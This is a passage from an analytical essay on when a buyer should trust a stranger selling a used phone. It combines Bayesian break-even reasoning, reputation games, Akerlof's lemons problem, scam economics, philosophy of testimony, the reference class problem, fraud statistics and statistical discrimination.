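The buyer breaks even if the phone has a 2/3 chance of arriving. If it does arrive, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the seller is incorruptible from 4/9 to (4/9) ÷ (2/3) = 2/3, so the buyer breaks even on the last sale too. A buyer who breaks even is indifferent to paying, and can pay just often enough to make the selfish seller indifferent between cheating now and cheating later. Each extra sale multiplies the required initial chance that the seller is incorruptible by another 2/3.

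| Sales remaining | Chance that the seller is incorruptible needed for the buyer to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.03% |

So a buyer who thinks that 2% of sellers are incorruptible should pay if at least ten sales remain, even though the other 98% would cheat if there were only one sale. In Raub's description of such a relationship, the buyer always pays and the seller always delivers for a while. Near the end, selfish sellers begin to cheat at random and the buyer sometimes declines to buy. Trade stops the first time either happens.

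This comes close to deriving trust from self-interest, but the required chance that a seller is incorruptible never reaches zero. If the buyer is certain that every seller is selfish, trust unravels completely again. A buyer with only a few sales ahead still has to know whether incorruptible sellers make up 2% of the market or 20%.

Cooperation depends on the kind of doubt players have about each other, as well as the amount. Kreps and colleagues also considered a player who might enjoy mutual cooperation, without following tit for tat. If only one player might be like that, and both know that the other player is selfish, cheating continues throughout. Doubt on both sides makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The result therefore depends on a belief about which unselfish types of people exist, and that belief cannot be derived from self-interest.

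### The homemade prior

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game. In each of eight periods, a lender decided whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan then decided whether to repay it. The experimenters usually made keeping the money more profitable for the borrower, but with a small probability that they controlled, they made repaying more profitable. The theory predicts that even borrowers who would rather keep the money will repay in the early periods, to look like the ones who prefer repaying, and default more and more often towards the end.

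After many repetitions of the eight-period game, people played roughly as predicted, except that borrowers repaid more often and until later in the game. Camerer and Weigelt found that this made sense if lenders believed the probability that a borrower preferred to repay was 0.17 higher than the experimenters had set it. They called this extra probability a "homemade" prior, because the participants had brought it with them. With the phone buyer's figures, a 17% chance that the seller is incorruptible would justify paying with five or more sales to go.

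Camerer and Weigelt chose the 0.17 estimate to close the gap between theory and behaviour, so it needed a further test. In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Ochs and Neral (1992) repeated the experiment with the same payoffs and got similar results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. Homemade priors could not explain this, and the prior that Ochs and Neral estimated from their own data did not match the earlier figure. However, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly and found that it predicted behaviour well.

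People probably do build reputations roughly as the theory describes, and come to the laboratory already expecting some strangers to be honest. But a buyer could not apply the 17% figure to another game, let alone to a marketplace.

### Which sellers come forward

Incentives also affect who offers the buyer a deal. The economist George Akerlof made this point about used cars. A car's owner knows whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but buyers can't tell. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded him a share of that year's economics prize, called his article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

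The example in *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) works just as well for used phones. Suppose phones are worth anything from £0 to £400 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. If buyers offer £200, only owners who value their phones at £200 or less will sell. Those phones are worth an average of £100 to their owners and £150 to buyers, so buyers lose £50 on average, even though the average across all phones is £200 to owners and £300 to buyers.

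Changing the price doesn't help. At £150 the best remaining phones disappear, and the average phone on offer is worth about £112 to a buyer. At £400 every phone is on offer, but the average one is worth £300. At any price up to £400, the phones on offer are worth on average three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody should buy. An average gain of £100 a phone is lost, even though every phone is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Economists call this process adverse selection.

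Whether the market collapses depends on the spread of quality. If the worst phone were worth £200 to its owner and the best £400, all of them could sell at £400, because the average would be worth £450 to a buyer. A buyer needs to know something about used phones to tell which case applies. Real markets also have remedies, such as the guarantees, licences and brand names that Akerlof lists. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying, which restores the incentive of repeat trade.

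Because of adverse selection, the buyer's base rate should be the share of working phones among those offered at this price, not the share among all phones in the country, which may be 95%. A low price drives away owners of good phones but does not deter a cheat who has no phone to send. The bargain prices that fraudsters advertise to attract buyers are therefore also evidence that the seller is dishonest.

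Akerlof thought that the losses from dishonesty included the honest trade it drives out as well as the money victims lose. If buyers offer less because some sellers cheat, honest sellers begin to leave and the share of cheats rises, so even an accurate base rate of cheating can go out of date.

Akerlof used the same idea to explain lending in Indian villages, where moneylenders charged 15%, 25% or even 50% while big city banks' prime rates were 6% to 10%. An outsider who borrowed from a bank to lend in the village would tend to attract the worst borrowers and lose money, because he didn't know the villagers as the local moneylender did. Akerlof also quotes a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village who gave credit to "anyone who anchors regularly in our bay" but thought twice about people he didn't know well. The shopkeeper relied on repeat trade and local knowledge, neither of which an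 outsider can easily copy.

### Why scam emails are implausible

Scammers have a selection problem too, because most of the people they contact will never pay. In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune and then asks for fees in advance. Many of these emails are absurd, and more than half of the emails collected on one website mention Nigeria, which many people associate with this fraud. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that the absurdity helps the scammer.

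A scammer's first email costs almost nothing, but the correspondence that follows is expensive, especially with people who get suspicious and drop out before paying. If a victim brings a net gain of G and a wasted correspondence costs C, writing back to everyone who replies is profitable only if the share who will eventually send money is above C / (G + C). This is the buyer's break-even formula, except that here the scammer is the one who risks a loss. If 1% of those who reply will pay, G must be more than 99 times C.

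Some invented figures show how a ridiculous email can earn a scammer more than a plausible one. Suppose a victim is worth £1,000 and a wasted correspondence costs £20. A plausible email brings 1,000 replies, ten of them from people who will pay. The scammer gains £10,000 but wastes £19,800 on the other 990, for a loss of £9,800. A ridiculous email brings 50 replies, five of them from people who will pay. The scammer gains £5,000 and wastes only £900, for a profit of £4,100.

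Herley's evidence is mainly an economic model and a count of where the emails claim to come from. He did not compare the earnings of plausible and implausible emails, and scammers copying one another could produce the same pattern. But if he is right, professional criminals have good reason to write bad emails, so the oddness of a message is not a reason to trust it.

A request to pay outside the platform may drive away buyers who have read the site's warnings and leave those most likely to pay. A fraudster therefore loses little by asking openly, so the buyer should not take openness as a sign of honesty.

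### The mail-order prophet

Selection can also produce a perfect record. Suppose a stranger sends a letter predicting that the price of a certain share will rise next week, and it does. The stranger sends a correct forecast every week for ten weeks, then offers the next one for a fee.

The sender, who knew nothing about shares, began by writing to 10,240 people, telling half that a share's price would rise and half that it would fall. Each week the sender wrote again only to those who had received the correct forecast. After ten weeks and 20,460 letters, ten people had received ten correct forecasts in a row.

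Bayes' rule protects a reader with a sensible prior, even one who has never heard of this trick. Say the reader starts with a one-in-a-million probability that the sender can really predict share prices without error. A genuine prophet would certainly get all ten right. With anyone else, whether a guesser or a fraudster, a given reader has a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of receiving ten correct forecasts. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,024, and the posterior odds are

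1 / 999,999 × 1,024 ≈ 1 / 977

Ten correct forecasts have raised the probability about a thousandfold, to roughly one in a thousand. The reader should keep the fee.

This reader would need 20 correct forecasts to reach about even odds, and a fraudster would have to start with more than a million people to be sure of showing someone 20 in a row. But a reader with a prior of one in a thousand would reach 51% after only ten.

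Those two readers reach different conclusions only because they held different beliefs before the first letter arrived. Experience of investors supports the lower prior, because hardly anyone predicts prices that reliably. The seller's incentives also support it, since a person who could do so would make far more by trading than by selling forecasts through the post. This argument is persuasive because the reader already knows how much money can be made in shares.

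## Whether trust needs evidence at all

A seller may say that a phone works, the battery is new and nobody has ever dropped it, and the buyer cannot check any of this before paying. Philosophers call what other people tell us testimony, and since the eighteenth century they have argued about whether a listener needs evidence that a speaker is reliable before believing what the speaker says. If no such evidence is needed, a buyer could reasonably trust a stranger without first learning how strangers behave.

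### Hume and Reid

Hume, in *Of Miracles*, held that belief in testimony rests on experience, like every other belief about matters of fact. He argued that nothing guarantees that what people say is true. We believe witnesses because we have found that their reports are usually right, and that people mostly remember things well, incline towards the truth and are ashamed to be caught lying. For Hume, a hundred experiences on one side and fifty on the other leave the matter in doubt, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. He also said that we grow suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, hesitate, protest too much or "have an interest in what they affirm", as the seller of a phone always does.

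Thomas Reid argued that we start out believing what people tell us and learn from experience when to doubt it. If belief in testimony came from experience, he reasoned, small children would believe almost nothing and the most experienced adults would believe the most. Instead, children believe everything they are told. Reid concluded that nature gives us two matching instincts, one to tell the truth and one to believe what we hear. He added that speakers cannot create this trust by vouching for their own honesty, because a promise persuades only someone who already assumes that the speaker is truthful.

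Reid was probably right that children believe what they are told by default, and psychologists have since found signs that adults do too. But a natural habit isn't necessarily justified, and Hume could accept all this while insisting that only experience shows the habit to be a good one. The two disagree less about sellers than they seem to. Reid thought that people lie only when something tempts them to, and he counted the disinterestedness of witnesses as a reason to believe them. That reason is missing when a seller could get £200 for a broken phone, because the money is a temptation to lie.

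### The modern argument

Hume's successors call themselves reductionists because they think the justification for believing testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they set two conditions for justified belief in testimony. The listener must have positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the testimony is reliable, and must have no good reason to doubt it. Non-reductionists, following Reid, require only the second condition.

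The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued against the first condition in 1992. To confirm that people generally tell the truth, I might check what Alice says by asking Bill, and check Bill by asking Carly. Eventually I must come back to Alice or ask a fourth person, so I am still relying on what people tell me. If I rely only on what I have checked for myself, I have far too little evidence, since almost nobody has personally verified much history, medicine or biology. So if reductionism were true, we would hardly ever be justified in believing what anyone tells us. Coady took this as a reason to reject reductionism, though a determined sceptic could accept that we are hardly ever justified.

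His argument is weaker for shopping than for history. Someone who has bought twenty used phones can compare each one with its description without asking anybody. The argument still applies to a first-time buyer who reads the seller's reviews, because reviews are also testimony.

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued for trusting by default in 1993. According to Graham's *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016), Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles you to accept any intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless you have stronger reasons not to. Burge thought that reason alone could establish this, because an intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it, and a rational being is, other things being equal, a source of truth. Graham grants the principle for the sake of argument but concludes that Burge fails to show that it rests on reason alone. People's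 reliability might instead depend on contingent facts about human social life.

The seller's case shows why the second step is doubtful. "This phone works" is intelligible and may well come from a rational person, but a rational person selling a broken phone also has a reason to say it.

Elizabeth Fricker, a British philosopher, objects that a default right to believe what people say would permit them to be gullible. It would entitle you to believe an anonymous blogger as long as you knew nothing against them. She also objects to treating all testimony as equally reliable, since people are much more reliable on some subjects than on others. She thinks an adult needs reasons to believe that a particular speaker is reliable on a particular occasion. A live video call in which the seller switches the phone on would help to provide such a reason.

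Critics reply that this asks too much. A traveller who has just arrived in a foreign city seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to the hotel, despite knowing nothing about the stranger. Three-year-olds could not meet the requirement, and Fricker exempts them. Some psychological evidence also suggests that adults are poor at spotting lies, so those who rely on their impressions of a speaker may have fewer good reasons than they think. The traveller's case doesn't transfer easily to the phone, though, because a passer-by gains nothing by sending someone to the wrong street.

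Non-reductionists reply to the charge of gullibility that the entitlement lapses when there is good reason for doubt. Some add that listeners must stay alert for such reasons. The two sides may therefore agree about the phone, depending on whether the seller's interest in the sale counts as a reason for doubt. If it does, the buyer needs something positive to outweigh it, and Burge's principle gives much the same advice as Fricker. If it doesn't, the buyer may by default believe any seller's description of a phone.

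### What the seller's word adds

Suppose that every seller with a working phone says it works, and 80% of sellers with a faulty one say the same. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, so it is very weak evidence. In a market where 95% of phones work, it raises the probability that this one works from 95% to 96%. In a market where half of them work, it raises the probability from 50% to 56%.

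If a faulty phone is worthless, the buyer still breaks even at 67%, so a buyer who pays gains £88 on average in the first market and loses £33 on average in the second. Almost all the difference comes from the share of working phones. Under the Acceptance Principle, a buyer who does not know which market this is, and has no other reason for doubt, is equally entitled to believe the seller in both.

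Burge can accept this. In Graham's account of Burge's theory, an entitlement requires that your capacity to understand and accept statements works properly and is reliable in normal conditions, which are roughly those in which human language evolved and you learned to speak. You keep the entitlement if you enter abnormal conditions, such as a market full of liars, without any sign that you have. A buyer there can reasonably believe the seller and still end up £200 worse off, because entitlement concerns whether a belief is reasonable to hold, not how often such beliefs turn out true in this market.

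### Learning from a bad start

Philosophers of testimony usually ask what any listener may believe, but the American political scientist Russell Hardin was more interested in what a particular person has had the chance to learn. In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, Hardin (1992) pointed out that rational choice accounts base trust on an objective assessment of its risks and benefits, but people have to choose using the knowledge they have. That knowledge can come from a long relationship with someone or from early experience, which may shape a person's capacity for trust for years afterwards.

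Suppose a newcomer's prior for the share of good sales in a market is Beta(3, 1), as if they had already seen three good sales and one bad one. The expected share is 75%, above the break-even point of 67%, so the newcomer buys a phone. If the phone is good, the expected share rises to 4/5, or 80%. If it never arrives, the expected share falls to 3/5, or 60%, which is below break-even, and the newcomer stops buying.

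In a market where 95% of sales go well, this happens to one newcomer in twenty. That person is wrong about the market but has made no mistake in reasoning. The error is hard to correct, because someone who has stopped buying gets no new evidence from purchases, whereas a buyer who trusts too readily will find out from the next bad one. Hardin similarly concluded that bad experience may lead to less trust and so to fewer opportunities for mutual gain. A disappointed buyer could try again with a £5 phone case, or ask friends how their purchases went. Asking friends means relying on testimony again, but from people the buyer knows.

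Hardin's account explains how two reasonable people can differ about the same seller, but it explains less about the priors they start with. The newcomer started out fairly trusting, with a Beta(3, 1) prior. With a uniform prior, whose expected rate is 50%, they would never have bought the first phone.

### Trust before distrust

Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, argues that everybody starts by trusting, as a matter of logic as well as psychology. To assess whether someone is trustworthy, you need a language and some methods of checking. Children acquire both by relying on adults before they can weigh reasons. So people cannot always require evidence of trustworthiness before they trust, because without trust nobody could gather such evidence.

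Coliva draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which compares some propositions to the hinges on which a door turns. One is "The earth has existed for a very long time". Historians don't investigate it, because they have to take it for granted to investigate anything else. Coliva calls our attitude towards such propositions hinge trust, and thinks it is the basic form of trust. It is a stance of unquestioning reliance, which we can take towards people, textbooks, our own memory or a car. It involves no prediction, so a buyer who pays because a calculation gives a 71% chance of honesty is not trusting the seller in her sense.

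On this account, distrust is to trust as illness is to health. It becomes reasonable after repeated or serious betrayals, but not after an occasional failure in unusual conditions. Hardin's newcomer, put off by a single missing parcel, might therefore be distrusting too soon, although Coliva allows that one betrayal can be enough when it concerns something important.

The philosopher Jason D'Cruz put to Coliva the case of a parent hiring a babysitter. A sensible parent neither trusts nor distrusts an unknown applicant, but checks their references first. Coliva agrees, and says the parent is cautious for prudential reasons, because the stakes are high, and may have no evidence against the applicant. She also concedes that it is reasonable to wait before trusting experts who contradict each other. She denies that default trust makes people gullible, because gullibility means ignoring signs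 that someone is untrustworthy, which default trust doesn't require.

Her answer about the babysitter covers most of what matters to a buyer, who also faces a stranger, could lose a lot, and has to decide whether to pay as well as what to believe. It can therefore be prudent for a buyer to seek evidence before paying, even if they don't need it to believe the seller.

Her everyday examples are also open to a Humean reading. She says that we trust a taxi driver when we first arrive in a new country, and denies that we do so only because we have gathered enough evidence about people. But an adult traveller has usually taken many taxis and knows that cities license them, and it is hard to find a traveller who has learned nothing about strangers.

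Crispin Wright, who also writes about hinges, thinks that trusting involves risk and so needs some kind of warrant, though not necessarily evidence. Coliva replies that hinge trust involves no risk, only dependence on other people and the world. Her claim is plausible for the belief that the earth is old. But it seems to conflict with her own remark that trust opens us up to being let down, and it doesn't fit paying a seller by bank transfer.

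Needing to trust somebody also doesn't justify trusting a particular seller. A child who trusted nobody would never learn to speak, but an adult who declines to buy a phone loses only a bargain. Coliva extends the default of trust to adults dealing with strangers by adding that our trust is usually not disappointed, but this is a claim about how people behave, and it is false in some markets.

Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, explicitly makes the case for default trust depend on how common fraud is. He discusses two deceptions among academics. In one, three hoaxers sent 20 bogus papers to journals, which had accepted seven before the hoax came to light. In the other, a neuroscientist invented an anthropology professor on Twitter and then announced her death from COVID-19. Levy argues that the people who were fooled behaved properly, because scientists can check only a tiny fraction of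 the work they rely on and would lose more than they gained by growing suspicious. But he defends default trust only until fraud is so common that trusting does more harm than good. This is the break-even condition applied to a whole community, and someone has to know roughly how common fraud is to tell whether it holds.

People can also trust for reasons unrelated to how likely the other person is to deliver. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a teenager with an important task in the hope that this will make them more trustworthy. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and some use it to argue that trust does not require believing that the other person will succeed. A parent might do this repeatedly with the same child, but a buyer making one payment is unlikely to reform the seller.

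### Beliefs that vouch for themselves

Someone who starts by trusting still has to learn which sources deserve it. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two ways to do this. The outcome-based method compares what a source reported with what turned out to be true, as when a clinic checks pregnancy test results against later births. The belief-based method compares the report with what you already think. If a stranger tells you that the earth is flat, you become very slightly more inclined to believe it and trust the stranger much less.

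The second way, judging a source by your own beliefs, is circular because the source has helped to form those beliefs, though it is tempting when outcomes are unavailable. A buyer who comes to think that a phone works because the seller says so learns nothing by then rating the seller as reliable for being right about the phone.

Von Sydow and colleagues studied this with a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson. Let P be the probability you give to a claim, and let x be the source's reliability, the probability that any one of its reports is true. You don't know x, so you spread your belief over its possible values, with an average of t. When the source supports the claim, your new probability is

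t × P / [t × P + (1 − t) × (1 − P)]

At the same time, you adjust the weight you give to each possible value of x in proportion to

x × P + (1 − x) × (1 − P)

This is the probability that a source of reliability x would make the report, given your current belief in the claim. If you already think the claim is likely, the report raises your estimate of the source's reliability.

The table applies these formulas to a seller who gives five assurances that the phone works. Both buyers treat each assurance as a separate report and start with a Beta(2, 1) prior for the seller's reliability, as the simulated agents did. They differ only in their prior probability that the phone works.

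| Assurances heard | First buyer: chance the phone works | First buyer: seller's reliability | Second buyer: chance the phone works | Second buyer: seller's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 10% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 18% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 21% | 47% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 19% | 41% |
| 4 | 97% | 79% | 14% | 36% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% | 8% | 31% |

The first buyer ends up nearly certain that the phone works and more confident in the seller, though nobody has checked the phone. After two assurances, the second buyer has come to think the seller is wrong more often than right, so they take each further assurance as evidence that the phone is broken.

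If both buyers had kept their estimate of the seller's reliability fixed at 67%, each assurance would have doubled the odds that the phone worked, and they would have finished at 97% and 78%. A fully Bayesian buyer would be more cautious than the first buyer and less suspicious than the second. Five matching reports could come from a reliable seller with a working phone or an unreliable one with a broken phone. Keeping track of both possibilities multiplies the odds by 6 in all, which gives 86% and 40%. The model loses this connection between seller and phone because it updates its estimates of them separately. Von Sydow and colleagues accept that its agents are only "naive" Bayesians and treat the method as a heuristic that they need to test.

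In simulation tests from 2018, isolated agents each received ten reports from a source whose reliability they didn't know. Agents who updated their trust in the source were about as accurate as those who kept it fixed, and slightly less accurate when the source was reliable. Neither kind did well when the source was usually wrong, even though the model allows for such sources.

When the agents began with the true base rate as their prior for the claim, those who updated their trust did somewhat better than those who did not, and their estimates of the source's reliability also improved. The base rate did not depend on the source, so it made the agents' beliefs a slightly better standard for judging the source. Large errors remained over much of the range.

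The 2019 simulations put 50 agents in a network where they could share their opinions about a claim that was always true. Each simulation ran for 50 steps and was repeated 100 times at each level of source reliability. With good sources, communication helped both kinds of agent, and those who updated their trust moved towards the truth faster at first. But with a source that was right 66% of the time, the fixed-trust agents overtook them. In some runs the updaters split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs, because each side had come to treat the other's reports as evidence for its own view. An isolated agent with fixed trust learns very slowly, but would eventually reach the truth as long as the source was right more often than not.

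The simulated agents never found out whether the claim was true. A buyer usually does once the parcel arrives, and can then judge the seller, although a good counterfeit might go unnoticed for months. By then the buyer has already paid, so what they learn helps with their next purchase from that seller, or someone else's.

### From a default to a number

In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan read Reid as saying that a person's first prior, which Bayes' rule doesn't supply, comes from common sense. A buyer may judge from common sense that most people are honest, but common sense doesn't distinguish a market with 2% cheats from one with 5%, and the decision about the bank transfer depended on that difference.

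The statistician Andrew Gelman commented under the post that people worry too much about priors, since a prior enters the calculation once and a likelihood enters with every new piece of data. The example of the seller's statement partly supports his view, because the assumption that 80% of sellers with faulty phones say they work is also a guess, and no default entitlement provides it.

An entitlement to believe permits you to accept what you hear until you have a reason not to, whether £2 or £200,000 is at stake. Unlike a prior, it has no size that a buyer can compare with a break-even probability. At most, the entitlement seems to constrain the prior. If people's statements are reliably true in normal conditions, the starting probability that a stranger is telling the truth should be above 1/2, and certainly above zero. This answers someone who thinks that every stranger must be lying,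 but it doesn't settle whether the phone buyer's probability has reached 67%.

Reid thought that even the greatest liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. Odds of 100 to 1 would be just enough for the Hambros manager to lend, if he stood to make £2,000 on a £200,000 loan. But Reid's figure covers everyday remarks, which people mostly have no reason to falsify, and he could only have got it by noticing how people talk.

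Fricker's complaint that testimony is too mixed a category applies to this figure and any other. A buyer could ask how often people tell the truth, how often sellers do, or how often sellers do when describing a used phone's battery, and the three answers would probably differ.

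## Choosing the comparison group

A rate of honesty describes a group of people, and every seller belongs to many groups. The person offering the phone sells on this site, sells phones, has a new account and asks for bank transfers. The comparison group is the one whose rate of honesty the buyer uses as the base rate for this seller. Philosophers call this group the reference class, and they call the difficulty of choosing it the reference class problem.

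The logician Venn illustrated the problem in *The Logic of Chance* with John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). To estimate the chance that Smith will live to sixty-one, you could look up survival rates for fifty-year-old Englishmen or for people with consumption. The two rates would be very different, and Smith belongs to both groups.

### One seller, four base rates

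Suppose a site has 10,000 sellers and knows which of them cheat. The figures below are invented. The last column uses each group's share of cheats as the prior, then updates it for the seller's request for payment by bank transfer, which divides the odds of honesty by 20.

| Comparison group | Sellers | Cheats | Share who cheat | Chance of honesty after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 71% |
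| Sellers of phones | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 55% |
| New accounts | 500 | 30 | 6% | 44% |
| New accounts selling phones | 20 | 3 | 15% | 22% |

The buyer breaks even at 67%, so they should pay if they compare this seller with everyone on the site, and walk away if they use any of the narrower groups. All four base rates are accurate, and the seller belongs to all four groups.

The buyer could also narrow the comparison group to sellers who ask for a bank transfer, which is equivalent to updating on that request. Of the 414 who ask, 120 are cheats, or 29%. That figure already takes account of the request, so a buyer who starts from it and then divides the odds of honesty by 20 counts the same evidence twice and puts the chance of honesty at 11% instead of 71%.

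### Whether another view of probability avoids the problem

The problem of choosing a comparison group is most obvious for frequentists, who define a probability as the share of a group that has some feature. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that gives any guidance.

On the classical view, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so it depends on how you list the cases. On the logical view, it measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence you include. Karl Popper thought a probability was the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, but the same sale can be described as "a seller on this site receives £200" or "a seller with a new account and an overdue rent bill receives £200", and the tendencies of these two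 set-ups may differ.

Subjectivists treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. Those who ask only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another don't have to choose a comparison group, but on their view a buyer who thinks a stranger is 30% likely to be honest is as reasonable as one who says 98%. Hájek calls such positions "no-theory theories". Subjectivists who want to rule out the odder priors usually add that beliefs should match known frequencies, and then they have to say which group's frequencies to use.

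The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat a probability as a degree of belief about the individual patient. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) replies that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should shape that belief.

Hájek responds by treating all probabilities as conditional. The chance that a seller is honest given that they sell phones and the chance given that their account is new are different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. The buyer then doesn't need to look for the seller's one true probability of honesty, but still has to decide which conditional probability to act on.

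### Narrow groups and blends

In principle, a buyer should use everything they know about the seller, but a group defined that narrowly usually contains only that seller and has no record. Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher who gave the problem its name, recommended using the narrowest group for which we have reliable statistics.

This is good advice, but it leaves open what counts as reliable. The narrowest group in the table has 20 sellers, three of them cheats. If 4% of such sellers cheated in the long run, like phone sellers in general, a group of 20 would contain three or more cheats about 4% of the time. An analyst who looked through a hundred groups of this size would therefore find several this bad by luck alone.

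A blend avoids having to choose a single group. The analyst can treat the rate for all phone sellers as 50 imagined sellers, two of them cheats, and add them to the 20 real ones:

(3 + 2) / (20 + 50) = 7.1%

This is an average that weights the narrow group's 15% by 2/7 and the wider group's 4% by 5/7. It implies a 39% chance of honesty after the request for a transfer.

With five imagined sellers, the blended rate would be 12.8%, and with 500 it would be 4.4%. The right number depends on how much groups of this kind typically differ, which a platform can estimate with the empirical Bayes method that Goldberg used for listings. A lone buyer would have to guess, but here all these blends lead to the same decision, to walk away.

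Sometimes there are no records for the overlap between two groups. Suppose the site knew the rates for phone sellers and for new accounts, but not for new accounts selling phones. The odds that a phone seller is a cheat are 2.04 times those for sellers in general, and for new accounts they are 3.13 times as high. If the two signs are independent, both among cheats and among honest sellers, the buyer can multiply them:

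1/49 × 2.04 × 3.13 = 0.13

Those odds correspond to a probability of 11.5%. The independence assumption could easily be wrong, for instance if cheats open new accounts specifically to sell phones.

Fraudsters can also move between groups. If buyers trust old accounts, fraudsters have a reason to buy or steal them, and the low base rate of fraud among those accounts will start to rise.

### What the fraud statistics offer

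Real buyers have much less information than the table provides. In the first half of 2026, UK losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick victims into making a payment themselves, rose by 22% to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Purchase scams accounted for 71% of these fraud cases in 2025. But the number of honest purchases may have risen too, so higher losses don't show that a purchase has become riskier.

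Fraud counts also vary by source. UK Finance recorded 171,631 purchase scams on personal accounts in 2025. It counts accounts, not people, and only cases in which someone lost money. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) interviews a sample of households in England and Wales about crimes they have experienced, including those they didn't report. It estimated about 1.1 million consumer and retail frauds in the year to March 2025, more than six times the UK Finance count. The ONS category is broader, including bogus callers and faulty or misdescribed goods, but the estimate excludes Scotland and Northern Ireland.

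Most victims do not appear in official records. In the year to June 2026, the ONS survey estimated 4.5 million frauds of all kinds, while the public made 348,944 reports directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service, or about one for every 13 frauds. Reports can also rise without an increase in fraud. The number that UK Finance passed to the service rose by 79% in a year, mainly because it was working more closely with its members.

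Reporting is low elsewhere in Europe too. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026) analysed a survey of 26,453 people and found that 24% had at some time been victims of online fraud. Of those, 35% had paid a fake online shop, or about 8% of everyone surveyed. Only 15% of victims had told the police.

Even a complete count of scams would leave the number of purchases unknown. If the 175,809 purchase scams of 2025 were among 10 million transfers to sellers, the scam rate was 1.8%. If they were among 500 million, it was 0.04%. With the invented request, the buyer's tipping point is 2.4%, so a moderate error in the number of purchases could change the decision.

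Surveys of shoppers come closer, since they include people whose purchases went well. EUbusiness reports that in Eurostat's 2025 survey, 35.4% of online shoppers in the EU had met some problem. The most common was slow delivery, and 10.4% had received wrong or damaged goods. These are shares of shoppers, not purchases. If each shopper had bought five things and problems occurred at random, 2.2% of purchases would have been wrong or damaged, or 0.5% if each had bought 20. The share of shoppers with a problem ranged from 4.5% in Portugal to 64.0% in Malta. Deliveries probably don't differ that much, so people in different countries may have different ideas of what counts as a problem.

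The share of sales that are bad also differs from the share of sellers who are bad. If 2% of sellers are cheats, but each takes five payments for every one taken by an honest seller, about 9% of payments go to cheats. Wary buyers lower the share of bad sales, because a scam that nobody falls for never appears in the statistics. A low share may therefore reflect buyers avoiding suspicious sellers rather than those sellers being honest.

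A buyer can therefore use official figures to rule out extreme priors, but not to choose between 2% and 5%. The platform is much better placed to estimate the rate, because it knows how many sales it has handled and how many customers complained.

### A group with no recorded fraud

Suppose a buyer finds records of 30 sellers of vintage cameras, none of whom has ever cheated. Setting the base rate of cheating to zero would be a mistake, because even if 10% of such sellers were cheats, 30 chosen at random would all be honest about 4% of the time. Even with records of 300 honest sellers, a rate of 1% would be only just implausible.

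If none of 30 camera sellers has cheated, the buyer might set the prior at zero. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, so the buyer would have to keep trusting a camera seller who demanded payment in gift cards. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. The buyer can avoid a prior of zero by blending in 50 imagined sellers from the whole site, one of them a cheat, which gives a rate of 1 in 80.

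Someone equally certain that every member of an ethnic group cheats will interpret each honest sale as a trick.

### Statistical discrimination

Most people who judge a stranger by ethnicity are less extreme, and may think only that one group is somewhat less reliable than another. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone treats individuals differently because of beliefs about their group's average. They contrast it with taste-based discrimination, in which people are willing to accept a loss to avoid a group they dislike.

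In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, Phelps (1972) described an employer who sees each applicant's test score and group. Since the test is an imperfect measure of ability, the employer's best estimate is a weighted average of the score and the group's mean. If the score has a weight of 0.6 and two applicants both score 80, the estimate is 86 for the one from a group with a mean of 95 and 84 for the one from a group with a mean of 90. This is the same calculation as the blend of seller groups, and an employer can make it without disliking either group.

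In *The Theory of Discrimination*, Arrow (1973) explained how acting on such a belief could make it true. If employers expect little of a group and won't hire its members for skilled work, those people have less reason to acquire skills. Akerlof's lemons model suggests that something similar could happen with sellers. If buyers offer a group less for its phones, the owners of good phones stop selling, and the average phone that group offers gets worse. The buyers' base rate would then be accurate because of their own low offers.

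Suppose the buyer's estimate is also accurate, with 4% of sellers from group A cheating and 2% from group B. One seller from each group makes the same request for a transfer. The chance that the seller is honest is 55% for group A and 71% for group B, so the buyer pays only the seller from group B.

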